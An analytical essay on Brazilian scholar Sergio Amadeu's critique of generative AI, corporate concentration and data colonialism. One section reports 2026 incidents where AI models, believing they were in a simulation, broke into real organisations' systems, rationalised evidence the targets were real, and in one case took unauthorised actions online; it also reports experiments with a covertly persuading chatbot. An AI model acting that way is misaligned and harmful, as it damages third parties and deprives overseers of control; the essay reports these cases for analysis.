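# Sergio Amadeu da Silveira on generative AI and Brazil's technological dependence

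## Who Sergio Amadeu is and what he means by "actually existing" AI

Sergio Amadeu da Silveira is a Brazilian political scientist who teaches at the Federal University of ABC (UFABC), in greater São Paulo. He is a veteran of the free software movement, which promotes programs that anyone may run, study, change and share. Brazilians usually call him Sergio Amadeu, but he publishes academic work under the surname Silveira. In essays and interviews since 2023, he has argued that current artificial intelligence (AI) concentrates power in a few US companies and deepens the dependence of countries such as Brazil. His main example is the large language model (LLM), a statistical model that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. The best-known product built on an LLM is ChatGPT, which the US company OpenAI released in November 2022.

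### From telecentres to the university

*Inteligência artificial* (Rodrigues, Malheiro et al., 2025), a book of interviews from the University of Porto, outlines Amadeu's career. He earned a first degree in social sciences in 1989, then a master's (2000) and a doctorate (2005) at the University of São Paulo. In 2001 and 2002 he coordinated electronic government for the city of São Paulo and created its telecentres, public rooms where residents of the poorer outskirts could use computers and the internet free of charge. The telecentres all ran free software. In *Digital Tribulations 9*, an interview published by the Institute of Network Cultures in February 2026, he said the network had 400 units and was the largest of its kind in the world.

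From 2003 to 2005, during Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's first term as president, Amadeu headed the National Institute of Information Technology, a federal agency, and coordinated the federal government's first committee for adopting free software. He pressed for a presidential decree that would bring free software into the whole federal administration, but never got one. Some twenty years later, he told the Institute of Network Cultures that the plan had displeased part of the government, including the ministers Antonio Palocci (finance) and Luiz Fernando Furlan (development and trade), and that some of his colleagues had preferred alliances with the large technology companies. He also recalled many clashes with Microsoft. This is his own account, and the ministers might describe the events differently.

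He then returned to academic life. He served two terms (2003-2005 and 2017-2020) on the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, which coordinates the country's internet policy. Since 2018 he has presented the podcast *Tecnopolítica*, which had passed 230 episodes by 2025. His early books dealt with digital exclusion and free software, and his later ones with privacy, the sale of personal data and the political effects of algorithms. In 2025 he co-edited two collections on AI, *Estudos sociopolíticos da Inteligência Artificial* with Sylvia Iasulaitis, and *Inteligência artificial, sociedade e classe* with Lia Ribeiro Dias, João Francisco Cassino and Joyce Souza Maldonado.

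Free software succeeded as engineering. Microsoft's lobbyists once told Brazilian officials that Linux, a free operating system, would not meet a government's needs. It now runs on most of Amazon's cloud servers and many of Microsoft's, and Google built Android on it. Yet users did not gain the control that the movement had hoped for, because the programs moved onto computers that large companies own. Amadeu concludes that an open licence gives little autonomy to people who depend on somebody else's machines. When he turns to AI, he therefore asks who owns the data centres, where the data came from and which country's law applies before he asks what the model can do.

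### The dated record of his remarks

ChatGPT set off a public debate in Brazil within months. In March, Andrade (2023) described in the magazine *Pesquisa FAPESP* how the system worked and what ethical questions its use raised. The available record of Amadeu's own remarks starts with Silveira (2023), an article that the site Outras Palavras published on 15 December and that does not name ChatGPT. He may well have discussed ChatGPT earlier that year, for instance on his podcast.

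His claims at that point were about AI in general and how states act. He argued that technology may be only a means for those who use it, but that for those who develop it, creating and leading it is an economic end in itself. He was answering consultants and salespeople for Big Tech (the largest US digital companies, chiefly Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft), who liked to repeat that technology is a means and never an end. As evidence, he compared Donald Trump's presidential order on AI of February 2019 with Joe Biden's of October 2023. He found that both aimed, to different degrees, to keep the United States at the front of AI worldwide, and he quoted a passage from Trump's order about opening foreign markets to the American AI industry while protecting the country's advantage. He wrote that Brazil was left with two roles, supplying its population's data to train the companies' systems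 and writing applications that feed those systems. He wanted the Brazilian state to build data and AI infrastructure under its own jurisdiction.

The orders are good evidence of what two US governments wanted, but little evidence of how far Brazil's position follows from it. The article offers less evidence about Brazil, mainly complaints that public bodies, including the judiciary, were handing their data to US companies. In March 2024, Lula had just asked for a "genuinely Guarani" AI, a reference to the indigenous people. Amadeu replied in an article that month (Silveira, 2024) that the first step was to stop giving public data away, since more than 70% of Brazilian universities had handed their email and file storage to Google and Microsoft.

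In 2025 he began to write about the models in more detail. The interview in Rodrigues and colleagues discusses OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama and the Chinese DeepSeek by name. *Soberania e Tecnodiversidade* (Silveira, 2025), an essay he submitted to the journal *V!RUS* in August 2025, describes what happens when someone asks ChatGPT a single question. Amadeu had co-edited a book on data colonialism, in which large companies extract data from people and poorer countries, in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He was therefore extending to language models a political position he already held.

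### Training, tokens and the machines behind them

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Before training, these numbers are arbitrary and the output is gibberish. Software cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("telecentre" might become "tele" and "centre"), and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A training algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Training repeats this step over trillions of tokens. Developers then adjust the parameters further, using chosen examples and human ratings, until the model answers questions usefully instead of merely continuing a text.

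During training, tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to acquire similar vectors. Amadeu refers to this in the interview when he speaks of numbers that keep distances from one another in a "latent space", the abstract space in which the vectors are points. He also singles out the Transformer, the design shared by all the models he names. *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by Google researchers, introduced it. Its central mechanism, attention, calculates how much each token should draw on the tokens before it. In "the minister read the decree and rejected it", attention lets the vector for "it" take in information from "decree".

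Inference is the use of a model after training, when its parameters stay fixed. The model produces one token, adds it to the text, and runs again for the next. Each run uses electricity. According to *Soberania e Tecnodiversidade*, inference for one simple question to ChatGPT uses 0.42 watt-hours, as much as a 10-watt LED lamp uses in 2.52 minutes. Amadeu cites seven hundred million queries a day, which at that rate would use about 294 megawatt-hours daily.

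Training takes far more computing at once. Amadeu cites an outside estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its 2023 model, on ten to thirteen trillion tokens, using 10,000 to 25,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, chips that carry out many calculations in parallel) for three to six months. OpenAI has not disclosed the real figures. Such chips sit in data centres, buildings full of servers with their own power supply and cooling. Cloud computing means renting out that capacity over the internet. Amazon began selling it in the 2000s, and governments and companies that had kept their own servers could now pay by use. The largest sites, called "hyperscale" data centres, let customers expand their workloads quickly. Amadeu quotes a count by the Synergy Research Group in which the number of these sites doubled between 2019 and 2024, to 1,136.

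### The definition

Amadeu says he prefers the expression "actually existing artificial intelligence" because "there is a lot of mystification" around the subject. The wording recalls "actually existing socialism", a phrase used to distinguish the Soviet-bloc states from socialism in theory. Amadeu's expression similarly distinguishes the systems that companies now sell from the thinking machines of publicity and fiction.

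Amadeu defines actually existing AI by its method and its equipment. He told Rodrigues and colleagues that it consists mainly of automated systems that use statistics, probability and prediction to build models from patterns in gigantic databases. He added that algorithms do not think or feel and are not alive. His account of the method follows Matteo Pasquinelli and Vladan Joler, whose *Nooscope Manifesto* divides machine learning into a training dataset (the thing observed), a learning algorithm (the instrument) and a statistical model (the resulting picture). *Soberania e Tecnodiversidade* describes AI as a colossal structure of data centres, fast computers, algorithms and databases, rather than a piece of software or a phone app. Amadeu calls this structure a "megamachine", a word he borrows from the historian Lewis Mumford.

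The part about method is accurate for language models, but the part about equipment fits training better than use. Dora Kaufman, a professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo who is interviewed in the same volume as Amadeu, points out that DeepSeek's R1 model came with smaller versions that run on less powerful devices. Such versions need a data centre to be trained, but not to run. Amadeu could reasonably reply that somebody still had to own that data centre.

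The expression also leaves room for other kinds of AI, whereas defining AI as whatever the leading companies build would not. Frank Rosenblatt built the Perceptron, an early network of artificial neurons, in 1957. Amadeu holds that this line of research became workable only once datafication, the conversion of human and non-human activity into digital data, had produced enough of it. If abundant data made one approach dominant, the present form of AI is a product of circumstances, and a society with other priorities might develop something else, though the definition does not prove this.

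Amadeu makes two criticisms of AI's statistical method. The first is that machine learning replaces causes with correlations. A model can therefore link things that are related in the data but not in the world, which he says leads to "statistical hallucinations", where models produce fluent falsehoods. The second is that neural networks contain hidden layers and therefore "are not explainable". He asks whether it is right for a state to make decisions about citizens using systems whose operations nobody can explain.

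He overstates this second point. Hidden layers are the layers between input and output, and anyone who has the model's parameters can inspect every number in them. Interpreting those numbers is harder, though researchers have made partial progress. But a citizen who loses a benefit because of a company's closed model has neither the numbers nor an explanation, so in that case his objection holds as stated. In any case, Amadeu directs his objection at people. He likes an indigenous leader's remark that nobody demands ethics from a microwave oven when it burns the dinner, and he wants to demand ethics from those who develop, sell and use AI.

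### Does AI lack general capability?

In *Soberania e Tecnodiversidade*, Amadeu writes that AI does not yet have general capability, which he explains as a single AI doing several distinct activities. Despite weekly announcements that AI will take control of humanity, he says, existing systems still carry out the specific activities for which their makers "trained" them.

By that definition, the claim was already wrong in August 2025. Two years earlier, Andrade had illustrated the range of requests to ChatGPT with romantic comedy scripts and a poem, in the metre of the *Odyssey*, about the football club Palmeiras winning the 1951 Copa Rio. Amadeu's own interview describes people using a model to condense hundreds of pages of technical reports, and a student who lets GPT summarise the novel *Grande Sertão: Veredas* and answer the homework questions. These tasks all involve text, but they are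 distinct, and no one built a separate system for each.

The range also extends to advanced mathematics. In a 2026 essay for the Brazilian series *Cadernos IHU Ideias*, Fortes and Cocco report that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved a new question that the Polish mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki had written for the FrontierMath benchmark. The official solution was unpublished, so the model could not simply look it up. It succeeded in only one of eleven runs, which is far from reliable, and the question was not an open research problem. But Amadeu's claim concerns range, and the same line of models also drafts comedy scripts.

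Developers do train their models on mathematics and code, and every skill can be traced to training of some kind. But the same is true of mathematicians, so this doesn't support Amadeu's claim that AI is narrow. His claim would be easier to defend if "general capability" meant the ability to do everything a person can do, which these examples don't show, but he set a less demanding standard. His account of the method still holds, since GPT-5.4 is also a statistical model that learned from enormous amounts of data. His mistake is to infer from how such a system learns that it can do only a few fixed things.

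Most of his political argument does not need the claim. The cost of training, the ownership of data centres, the flow of Brazilian data abroad and the reach of US law are the same however many uses a model has. General capability arguably strengthens his case. He told Rodrigues and colleagues that models increasingly mediate cognitive activities people used to perform themselves, and that this adds to the power of the companies that control the models. A company whose single model serves programmers, lawyers and researchers has more of that power than one that sells a separate tool for each.

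Amadeu dismisses the fear that AI might escape human control partly because he claims that AI systems are trained for narrow tasks. His second reason is that the owners of the algorithms are gaining power, not the algorithms themselves. That may be right, but once systems have broad abilities, the argument needs evidence about how well their owners control them, which the claim about narrow training does not provide. General models also complicate his preference for smaller systems built for local needs from modest amounts of data. A public body would give up little by building its own system if every AI system did only one job, but it gives up a good deal when general models are available, so Amadeu has to show that the autonomy is worth the loss.

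## Why he thinks language models concentrate power in a few companies

Amadeu argues that few companies can pay for the enormous amounts of data and computing power that current AI needs. Those companies have therefore taken the lead in AI research from the universities, he says. They also run the models that more and more people use to work and look things up, which brings them money and lets them influence public opinion. He made this argument when Rodrigues and colleagues asked him how AI models deepen inequalities of power and wealth. He began his answer by calling AI a hope of "Capital" for raising productivity while depending as little as possible on human labour.

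### The megamachine

Amadeu found the word "megamachine" in the work of the political theorist Langdon Winner, who had taken it from Mumford. Amadeu defines it as a highly organised system in which technology works together with the bureaucracies, armies and industries that coordinate it on a large scale. Mumford counted people as parts of the machine, and his earliest example was the workforce that built the Egyptian pyramids. He called such systems authoritarian and contrasted them with the small-scale, "democratic" techniques of crafts and local trade.

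Amadeu's modern example of centralised technology is the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bomb. It centralised scientific and technical knowledge to an extreme degree, had a rigid hierarchy and answered to a political and military command. Amadeu says AI might have been different because it works on thought, but that it follows the same pattern. Generative AI depends on equipment and on the people who keep it running, from badly paid workers in the early stages of training to engineers and data scientists.

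The comparison with the Manhattan Project fits AI's scale and division of labour better than its chain of command. The Manhattan Project had one customer and worked in secret, whereas Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek compete for the same users, and Google's researchers published the Transformer design. Amadeu praises that publication in the interview as an example of what open knowledge makes possible. He is right that OpenAI now discloses little about how it trains its models. Still, rival companies don't form a single machine unless somebody directs them all, and the US presidential orders he cites show that the government wants its industry to lead, but not that it commands the companies.

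He uses electricity to show how an everyday act depends on the whole structure. In his lamp example, a simple question to ChatGPT uses 0.42 watt-hours, so 700 million questions a day use 294 megawatt-hours. In *Soberania e Tecnodiversidade*, he compares this to the consumption of 35,000 US homes. The comparison comes from *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025), which estimates the electricity use, water use and carbon emissions from running 30 language models.

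The two figures don't match. A steady 294 megawatt-hours a day comes to about 107,000 a year, but Jegham and colleagues put the annual use of 35,000 homes at 377,685 megawatt-hours. By Amadeu's numbers, ChatGPT would use as much electricity as about 10,000 homes.

The gap comes from two assumptions missing from the paper's abstract, which Amadeu quotes. Jegham and colleagues start with 700 million questions for GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and assume that use grew by 20% a month from January to May 2025 and more slowly after that. This gives 772 billion questions for the year, about three times the total without growth. They also assume that one question in five is longer and uses about 1.2 watt-hours, which raises the average to 0.58 watt-hours. At that average, 772 billion questions use roughly 447,000 megawatt-hours, within their published range of 391,509 to 463,269. The comparison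 with 35,000 homes therefore holds for the year they modelled, but not for the calculation Amadeu attaches it to.

Even the larger total equals a constant draw of about 51 megawatts, which a single large data centre can handle. That total is also an estimate for one model. Amadeu's lamp comparison is fair for GPT-4o in 2025, but it is a poor guide to the energy other models use per question. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, use far more. Jegham and colleagues estimate about 7 watt-hours for a short question to OpenAI's o3 and almost 24 for one to DeepSeek-R1.

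### The price of a model

The *AI Index Report 2024*, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, which Amadeu cites, estimates that the computing to train two 2023 models cost about $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In his essay he uses a lower estimate for GPT-4, at least $63 million, which the analysts Dylan Patel and Gerald Wong published in 2023. All these figures are estimates by outsiders and exclude salaries and failed experiments.

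He concludes that few countries can afford to train models of this size. The cost alone doesn't support that, since many governments could spend $191 million on something they thought essential. They would have more trouble getting tens of thousands of installed chips, staff who have trained such models before, and the money to repeat the process for the next model.

The distribution of data centres is therefore better evidence for his argument than training costs. He reports that the United States has 54% of hyperscale infrastructure, China 16% and Europe 15%. These figures come from the Synergy Research Group's count of March 2025. According to its title, the 54% is a share of capacity, which the industry measures by the electrical power a site can draw, rather than of the number of sites. The count assigns capacity by location rather than by owner, and US companies operate many data centres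 abroad, so their share of the world's capacity is probably higher.

Training costs for a given level of ability can also fall, as two of Amadeu's own figures show. He cites the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-3 (more than $4 million) and Meta's LLaMA (more than $2.4 million) as signs of rising expense. But LLaMA, the cheaper of the two, came out in 2023, three years after GPT-3, and Meta's researchers reported that even a smaller version of it beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks.

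DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025, is a harder case for Amadeu's argument. He accepts that it trained a model with less than 20% of the computing resources that Silicon Valley companies use. But he replies that it still needed thousands of Nvidia chips, so AI still depends on large amounts of data and computing, which favours the few companies that have both. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underneath R1, gives the number as 2,048, which is only just "thousands". Estimates for GPT-4 run from 10,000 to 25,000. A large public research centre could assemble two thousand chips. The chips DeepSeek used did not belong to Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft, so his reply shows that a good model needs a lot of hardware, but not that those companies have to own it.

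He also quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the company's problem was never money but the ban on advanced chips. The quote fits Amadeu's wider politics, because the ban is US policy, but it changes the premise, because DeepSeek lacked the US government's permission to buy the chips.

DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable equipment can run and adapt the model without asking DeepSeek. In the same volume of interviews, Kaufman notes that by 31 January 2025, eleven days after the release, the model-sharing site Hugging Face offered more than 700 models based on V3 and R1, with about five million downloads. Other Chinese models followed, and she sees a possible trend towards AI as a commodity, with no single dominant model. She adds that DeepSeek did not release its training data or its full training code. Without these, people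 who download the weights can't repeat the training and have to wait for somebody else to produce the next version.

More recently, Anthropic, a leading US company that makes the Claude models, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the models it released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. Part of that progress happens after the first and longest stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes "pretraining loss" as a measure of how well a raw model compresses text, before reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) teaches it to write code or solve scientific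 problems. Three successive Claude models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability.

This weakens the link between the size of a training run and the ability of the model, but 10²⁶ operations is still a lot of computation. Nvidia's A100, the type of chip used for GPT-4, performs at most 312 trillion operations a second at the precision usual in training. If 25,000 of them ran for 90 days at a third of that speed, they would complete about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic's ceiling of 10²⁶ is about five times that, although some of its models stayed well below it.

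Efficiency doesn't necessarily spread power either. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, who said that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors and that computing remains an important basis for AI research. A company that keeps an efficient method secret, instead of publishing it for everyone's benefit, has an advantage that rivals can't get simply by buying chips.

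Running a model for the public is a separate expense from training it. Jegham and colleagues cite estimates that use can account for up to 90% of the energy a model consumes over its lifetime. R1 was cheap to train, but it used the most energy on short questions of the 30 models they compared. They also expect cheaper AI to increase total energy consumption, because people will use it more. Amadeu's premise about cost is therefore strongest for the newest models and for services with hundreds of millions of users. It is much weaker for an organisation that wants a capable model for its own staff and can accept one about a year behind.

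### Who directs the research

Universities released most of the notable machine-learning models until 2014. Since then, Amadeu says, companies have taken over. He cites AI Index figures showing that industry produced 32 notable models in 2022 and academia three. The 2023 figures were 51 from industry, 15 from academia, and another 21 from collaborations between the two.

He writes that the second count confirmed the trend, but academia did better in 2023, with one model for every three or four from industry instead of one for every eleven. Industry's share of notable models then rose from about 60% in 2023 to nearly 90% in 2024, according to the 2025 edition of the AI Index. Amadeu also credits the 51 models to "Big Techs", while the index's category is "industry", which includes start-ups and companies outside the United States. Corporate dominance is well supported, but these figures don't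 show how much of it belongs to the few companies he has in mind.

He calls the result "epistemic colonisation", an idea he credits to Pasquinelli and Joler. In one part of the interview he means that corporations now control the science of AI and choose what to study for business reasons. Elsewhere he means a belief among scientists that enough data will reveal every correlation and so make everything controllable, even though causes may lie far from anything recorded in the data. One can accept either idea without the other, since a university laboratory may also put too much faith in data and a company may fund careful work on causes.

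A count of AI models can show who builds them, but it can't identify the research questions that go unstudied. Universities also do AI research that doesn't involve building models, and according to the 2025 AI Index they were still the leading source of highly cited AI research. Amadeu would have a stronger argument if he pointed to what outsiders can't find out. Jegham and colleagues had to infer which chips OpenAI was using from the speed of its responses, because the companies don't publish the energy use of individual models. Researchers who estimated the computing behind Claude generally guessed too high, according to McCandlish, and learned this only when Anthropic chose to tell them. In both cases the companies decided what independent researchers could know about AI, which is close to what Amadeu means by control of knowledge.

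### From answers to opinions

Amadeu argues that those who run the models have both economic and political power. Their economic power grows because they keep accumulating data from users and make money from it later. Politically, they have an enormous capacity to shape a society's opinions through the answers their models give. This second claim extends his earlier work on social media, where he argued that platforms "modulate" behaviour by choosing what each person sees. A chatbot can influence people further because it also writes the text they read.

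In two experiments from 2026, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The capacity Amadeu describes therefore exists, at least when a model is used to persuade.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something closer to his worry in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

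Quiet bias in everyday answers thus changed views much less than open argument did, and people can at least recognise open argument and walk away from it. Even a one-point shift could matter, since Lula won the 2022 presidential election by 1.8 percentage points and a company with a popular chatbot reaches far more people than any campaign's canvassers. But a view on one economic policy is easier to change than a vote, and the experiment measured the effect of deliberately slanting a chatbot, not whether any company does so. It also concerned a subject on which people already had opinions. Amadeu's claim may be more plausible for subjects on which people have no opinion and simply accept the first answer they get, but he offers no evidence for this.

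A model's slant also matters more if most Brazilians put their questions to that one company's model, because it then reaches nearly everyone. If they divide their questions among several American and Chinese models, the slants may partly cancel out, unless the models all lean the same way.

### Owners and algorithms

Amadeu ends his answer to Rodrigues and colleagues by claiming that the danger lies in the people who control algorithms, not in algorithms becoming autonomous. Events in 2026 tested how much control those people have.

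In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and the connection was real. Anthropic found that the models had acted recklessly and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. One model stopped as soon as it realised they were. Researchers later replayed parts of the most serious case with stronger hints that the environment was real, and the model continued until they gave it unmistakable proof.

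Part of this supports Amadeu. The models kept to the exercises they had been given, and Anthropic found no goals of their own, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. That is far from full autonomy, let alone domination. A human mistake also made this possible, and he could fairly say that the company should be held accountable for it.

But Anthropic didn't want these break-ins, and its checks before release hadn't warned it that its models might behave this way. One incident took place in January and came to light only in August. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed a similar escape from a test environment that July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a further case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute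 had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and the model took actions online that nobody had authorised. A system without a will of its own can still do serious harm that its owner neither ordered nor noticed.

In some ways, each of the two dangers makes the other worse. When a few companies supply most of the models, a fault in one model reaches many users at once, and the public depends on its owner to explain what went wrong. When Anthropic searched its own records, it missed one incident the first time. It initially described the others as closer to operational failures, then concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault. It has since given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to investigate. Breaking up the companies' power wouldn't solve the problem of control, however, because more organisations would have to keep capable models in check, most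 of them with less money and expertise than Anthropic.

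## Data and labour: Brazil's place in what he calls data colonialism

Amadeu's argument about data is specific to countries such as Brazil, unlike his complaint about concentrated power, which would apply in any country. Companies collect data from people everywhere, he says, but the profits, skilled work and decision-making are concentrated in the few countries where those companies are based. He calls this data colonialism, a term other writers use in different senses.

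### What the term covers

The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias made the term "data colonialism" widely known. In Amadeu's summary for Rodrigues and colleagues, they describe how digital corporations convert almost every flow of life into data, which they then extract, store and process. Amadeu accepts this description but objects that extraction affects countries differently. For example, a nurse in Boston and a nurse in Recife may give the same app the same data, but only the nurse in Boston lives in the country where the company employs most of its engineers and answers to lawmakers.

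The South African researcher Michael Kwet uses "digital colonialism" to mean US power over other countries through hardware, software and network connectivity. Amadeu thinks the evidence supports Kwet but adds data as a fourth element. This fits what Amadeu learned from free software about relying on other people's machines.

Amadeu also draws on the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who argued that colonialism has ended as a political structure but "coloniality" survives in culture and ways of thinking. Amadeu told the Institute of Network Cultures that many left-wing public managers in Brazil "identify with the colonizer" and buy technology as if it were neutral. This is the hardest part of his case to test, because an official who rents servers from Amazon may be deferring to the United States or may just have compared prices. In a chapter of Iasulaitis and Silveira, Amadeu and Rodolfo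 Avelino accept that renting cloud capacity cost customers less than running their own data centres. Better evidence of coloniality would be officials turning down a Brazilian service that was as good as a foreign one and no more expensive.

The same chapter contains his most usable definition of data colonialism. He and Avelino write that it is evident when countries and communities cannot keep and control their own data under their own jurisdiction. Following the legal scholars Angelina Fisher and Thomas Streinz, they count the power to decide what becomes data as part of that control. One can check this definition case by case by asking who holds a set of records and whose courts can demand them.

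He has not always settled on one term. In *Neocolonialismo ou imperialismo de dados*, whose title is a question, he compares digital colonialism, data colonialism and "platform imperialism". He relates all three to dependency theory, a Latin American school that attributed the region's poverty to its place in the world economy.

### Three roles and a health chatbot

Amadeu told Rodrigues and colleagues that the international division of labour leaves countries such as Brazil three roles: handing their people's data to Big Tech, buying the products made from those data, and building applications on models that Big Tech has trained. His December 2023 article had listed only the first and third.

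Some figures on the software market fit the second and third roles. *Índice de soberania digital* (Silveira and Xiong, 2025) cites an industry survey in which software developed in Brazil made up only 24.8% of the software used there in 2023. Of the 9,062 Brazilian companies that developed software, 92.4% had fewer than 100 employees. These figures cover all software, so they show a dependence that began before language models.

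Suppose a Brazilian firm builds a health chatbot on a US company's model. A patient writes that she has diabetes and her foot has gone numb. The firm's program adds instructions and perhaps part of her medical record, sends everything to the US company's computers and receives an answer. The firm pays for each token. It then plays all three of Amadeu's roles at once.

However, the first role is weaker here than he suggests. The leading US companies' standard terms for business customers generally rule out training on a customer's data unless the customer agrees, so the patient's words may never improve the model, though they still pass through computers that the Brazilian firm doesn't control. The firm's own role isn't trivial either, because it sets its prices, employs developers and keeps the relationship with its patients. But it is vulnerable because the supplier can raise its fee, withdraw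 the model or launch a rival health service.

If the firm instead downloads an open-weight model, such as one of DeepSeek's, and runs it on its own servers in Brazil, the patient's message stays with the firm. The model's developer never receives the message, so it could not hand it to a court. The firm pays no fee per question, and nobody can withdraw its copy of the model. But it still buys foreign chips and depends on somebody abroad to choose the training data and produce the next version. It also has to protect the medical records itself, which a small company may do worse than Amazon would.

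The three roles are therefore separable, although Amadeu presents them together. Changing where the model runs ends the first role, reduces the second and leaves much of the third. If the firm ran the same open model on servers rented from a US company, that company would again hold its patients' data, so control of the data depends more on who hosts the model than on which country it comes from.

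### Work, workers and unions

In November 2025 Amadeu spoke at Brazil's Chamber of Deputies on behalf of FENAJUD, a federation of unions for state court employees. His slides, *Inteligência Artificial no Sistema de Justiça* (Silveira, 2025), describe AI as reproducing the functions of human labour, not human intelligence. This idea underlies his remark that AI is capital's hope of producing more with less human work. He compares AI to industrial machinery, which he says also mainly served capital.

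He doesn't think AI's effect on work is fixed. He told Rodrigues and colleagues that AI could take over repetitive tasks and shorten the working day, but that companies now use it to get as much as possible out of their workers. Algorithmic management, in which software assigns tasks and measures performance, adds new forms of control and makes work more intense. In the collection by Dias and colleagues, he describes a growing number of people without contracts, rights or fixed pay, who are self-employed in name but have no autonomy.

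In her own interview, Kaufman draws on the economist Daron Acemoglu to reach a similar view. He argues that AI can replace workers without creating enough new jobs, or can extend what they can do, depending on institutions and policy. Kaufman and Amadeu differ mainly over who has to act. She wants long-term state strategies, flexible regulation and cooperation between universities, industry and government, while he puts more weight on unions and social movements.

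Evidence on generative AI and jobs in the region is still mostly about what could happen. *Buffer or Bottleneck?* (2024), a study by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank, estimated that generative AI could affect 26% to 38% of jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean, with 2% to 5% at risk of full automation. The estimates predate the much more capable models of 2025 and 2026, so they may be too low. They also measure exposure rather than job losses, and cannot show whether Brazilian employers are using AI as Amadeu says.

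His claims about the people who prepare training data are better supported. He and Avelino explain that a company building a face-recognition system pays people to mark thousands of images as containing a face or not, and the algorithm learns from their labels. Boa Sorte (2025), in *Ramificações do colonialismo digital*, treats the harsh conditions of such annotators, and of content moderators, as a hidden layer of digital colonialism. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya earned between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI. Brazilians also do this kind of work through online platforms, but Amadeu does not say how many do it or what they are paid. If Brazil supplies cheap labour for training as well as data, his list of three roles should include that labour as a fourth.

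He asks unions to fight for regulation that protects labour rights and for automated systems that improve working conditions. His other two demands concern public infrastructure and open technology. Collective bargaining over specific systems would be a natural next step, but he doesn't say what a union should ask for, such as advance notice, a say in how software measures performance, or shorter hours when output rises.

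Amadeu (2024) presented proposals from the federation FENAJUD to the National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts. FENAJUD wanted to stop courts from storing data outside Brazilian jurisdiction, and to stop foreign-controlled companies from training AI on strategic or sensitive court data. These demands about data are connected to jobs because court files record how clerks and judges do their work, so a company that trains AI on the files may learn to automate that work. The proposals would not prevent a Brazilian company from doing the same.

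### Where Brazil keeps its public data

University email is the best documented of Amadeu's examples. Silveira and Xiong report that Google hosts the mailboxes of 114 of Brazil's 154 public universities and Microsoft those of 26. Together the two companies serve 91% of these universities, above the "more than 70%" Amadeu gave in March 2024. The other 14 apparently use an alternative. The figures come from a Brazilian monitoring project, the Observatório da Educação Vigiada. According to *Soberania e Tecnodiversidade*, the national research network RNP advised universities to put their data in Big Tech's cloud services between 2018 and 2022.

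In the same essay, Amadeu says that teenagers' school performance records are stored on Microsoft's Azure cloud and that part of the public health system's data was on Amazon's until mid-2025. He cites no document for either claim. Both are plausible, but without knowing which databases he means, readers can't tell how many people they cover or how sensitive the records are.

Amadeu overstates when he writes that Brazil doesn't require even government data to stay in the country. The general data protection law has no such requirement, as he and Xiong correctly note. But a 2021 security rule for federal bodies, Normative Instruction No. 5 of the president's Institutional Security Office, requires those using cloud services to keep access-restricted information in Brazil. Amadeu could answer that the rule only governs where data is stored. Amazon and Microsoft both have data centres in the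 state of São Paulo, so an agency can follow the rule and remain their customer.

He makes the same complaint about Serpro and Dataprev, two state-owned companies that process federal data, including tax and social security records. He told the Institute of Network Cultures that Serpro acts as a broker, reselling Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft services to the government. *Soberania digital*, a November 2026 article in the trade publication Capital Digital, supports him. It found that federal services still relied on Amazon, Google, Oracle, Microsoft and the Chinese company Huawei, often with Brazilian state companies as intermediaries. It also found that the contracts did not always make clear who controlled the technology, who could access strategic information or how much each supplier earned.

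Storing data in Brazil does not protect people from their own governments. Amadeu gives the example of Paraná, where the state requires teachers to photograph pupils so that software can take attendance by facial recognition.

### What the Cloud Act allows

Amadeu's legal argument rests on the Cloud Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018 after a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Under the Act, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must comply with a valid order for data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored, including in São Paulo. US agencies still cannot search Brazilian records at will. They need a legal order, normally a warrant if they want the content of messages, and a provider can sometimes contest an order that conflicts with foreign law.

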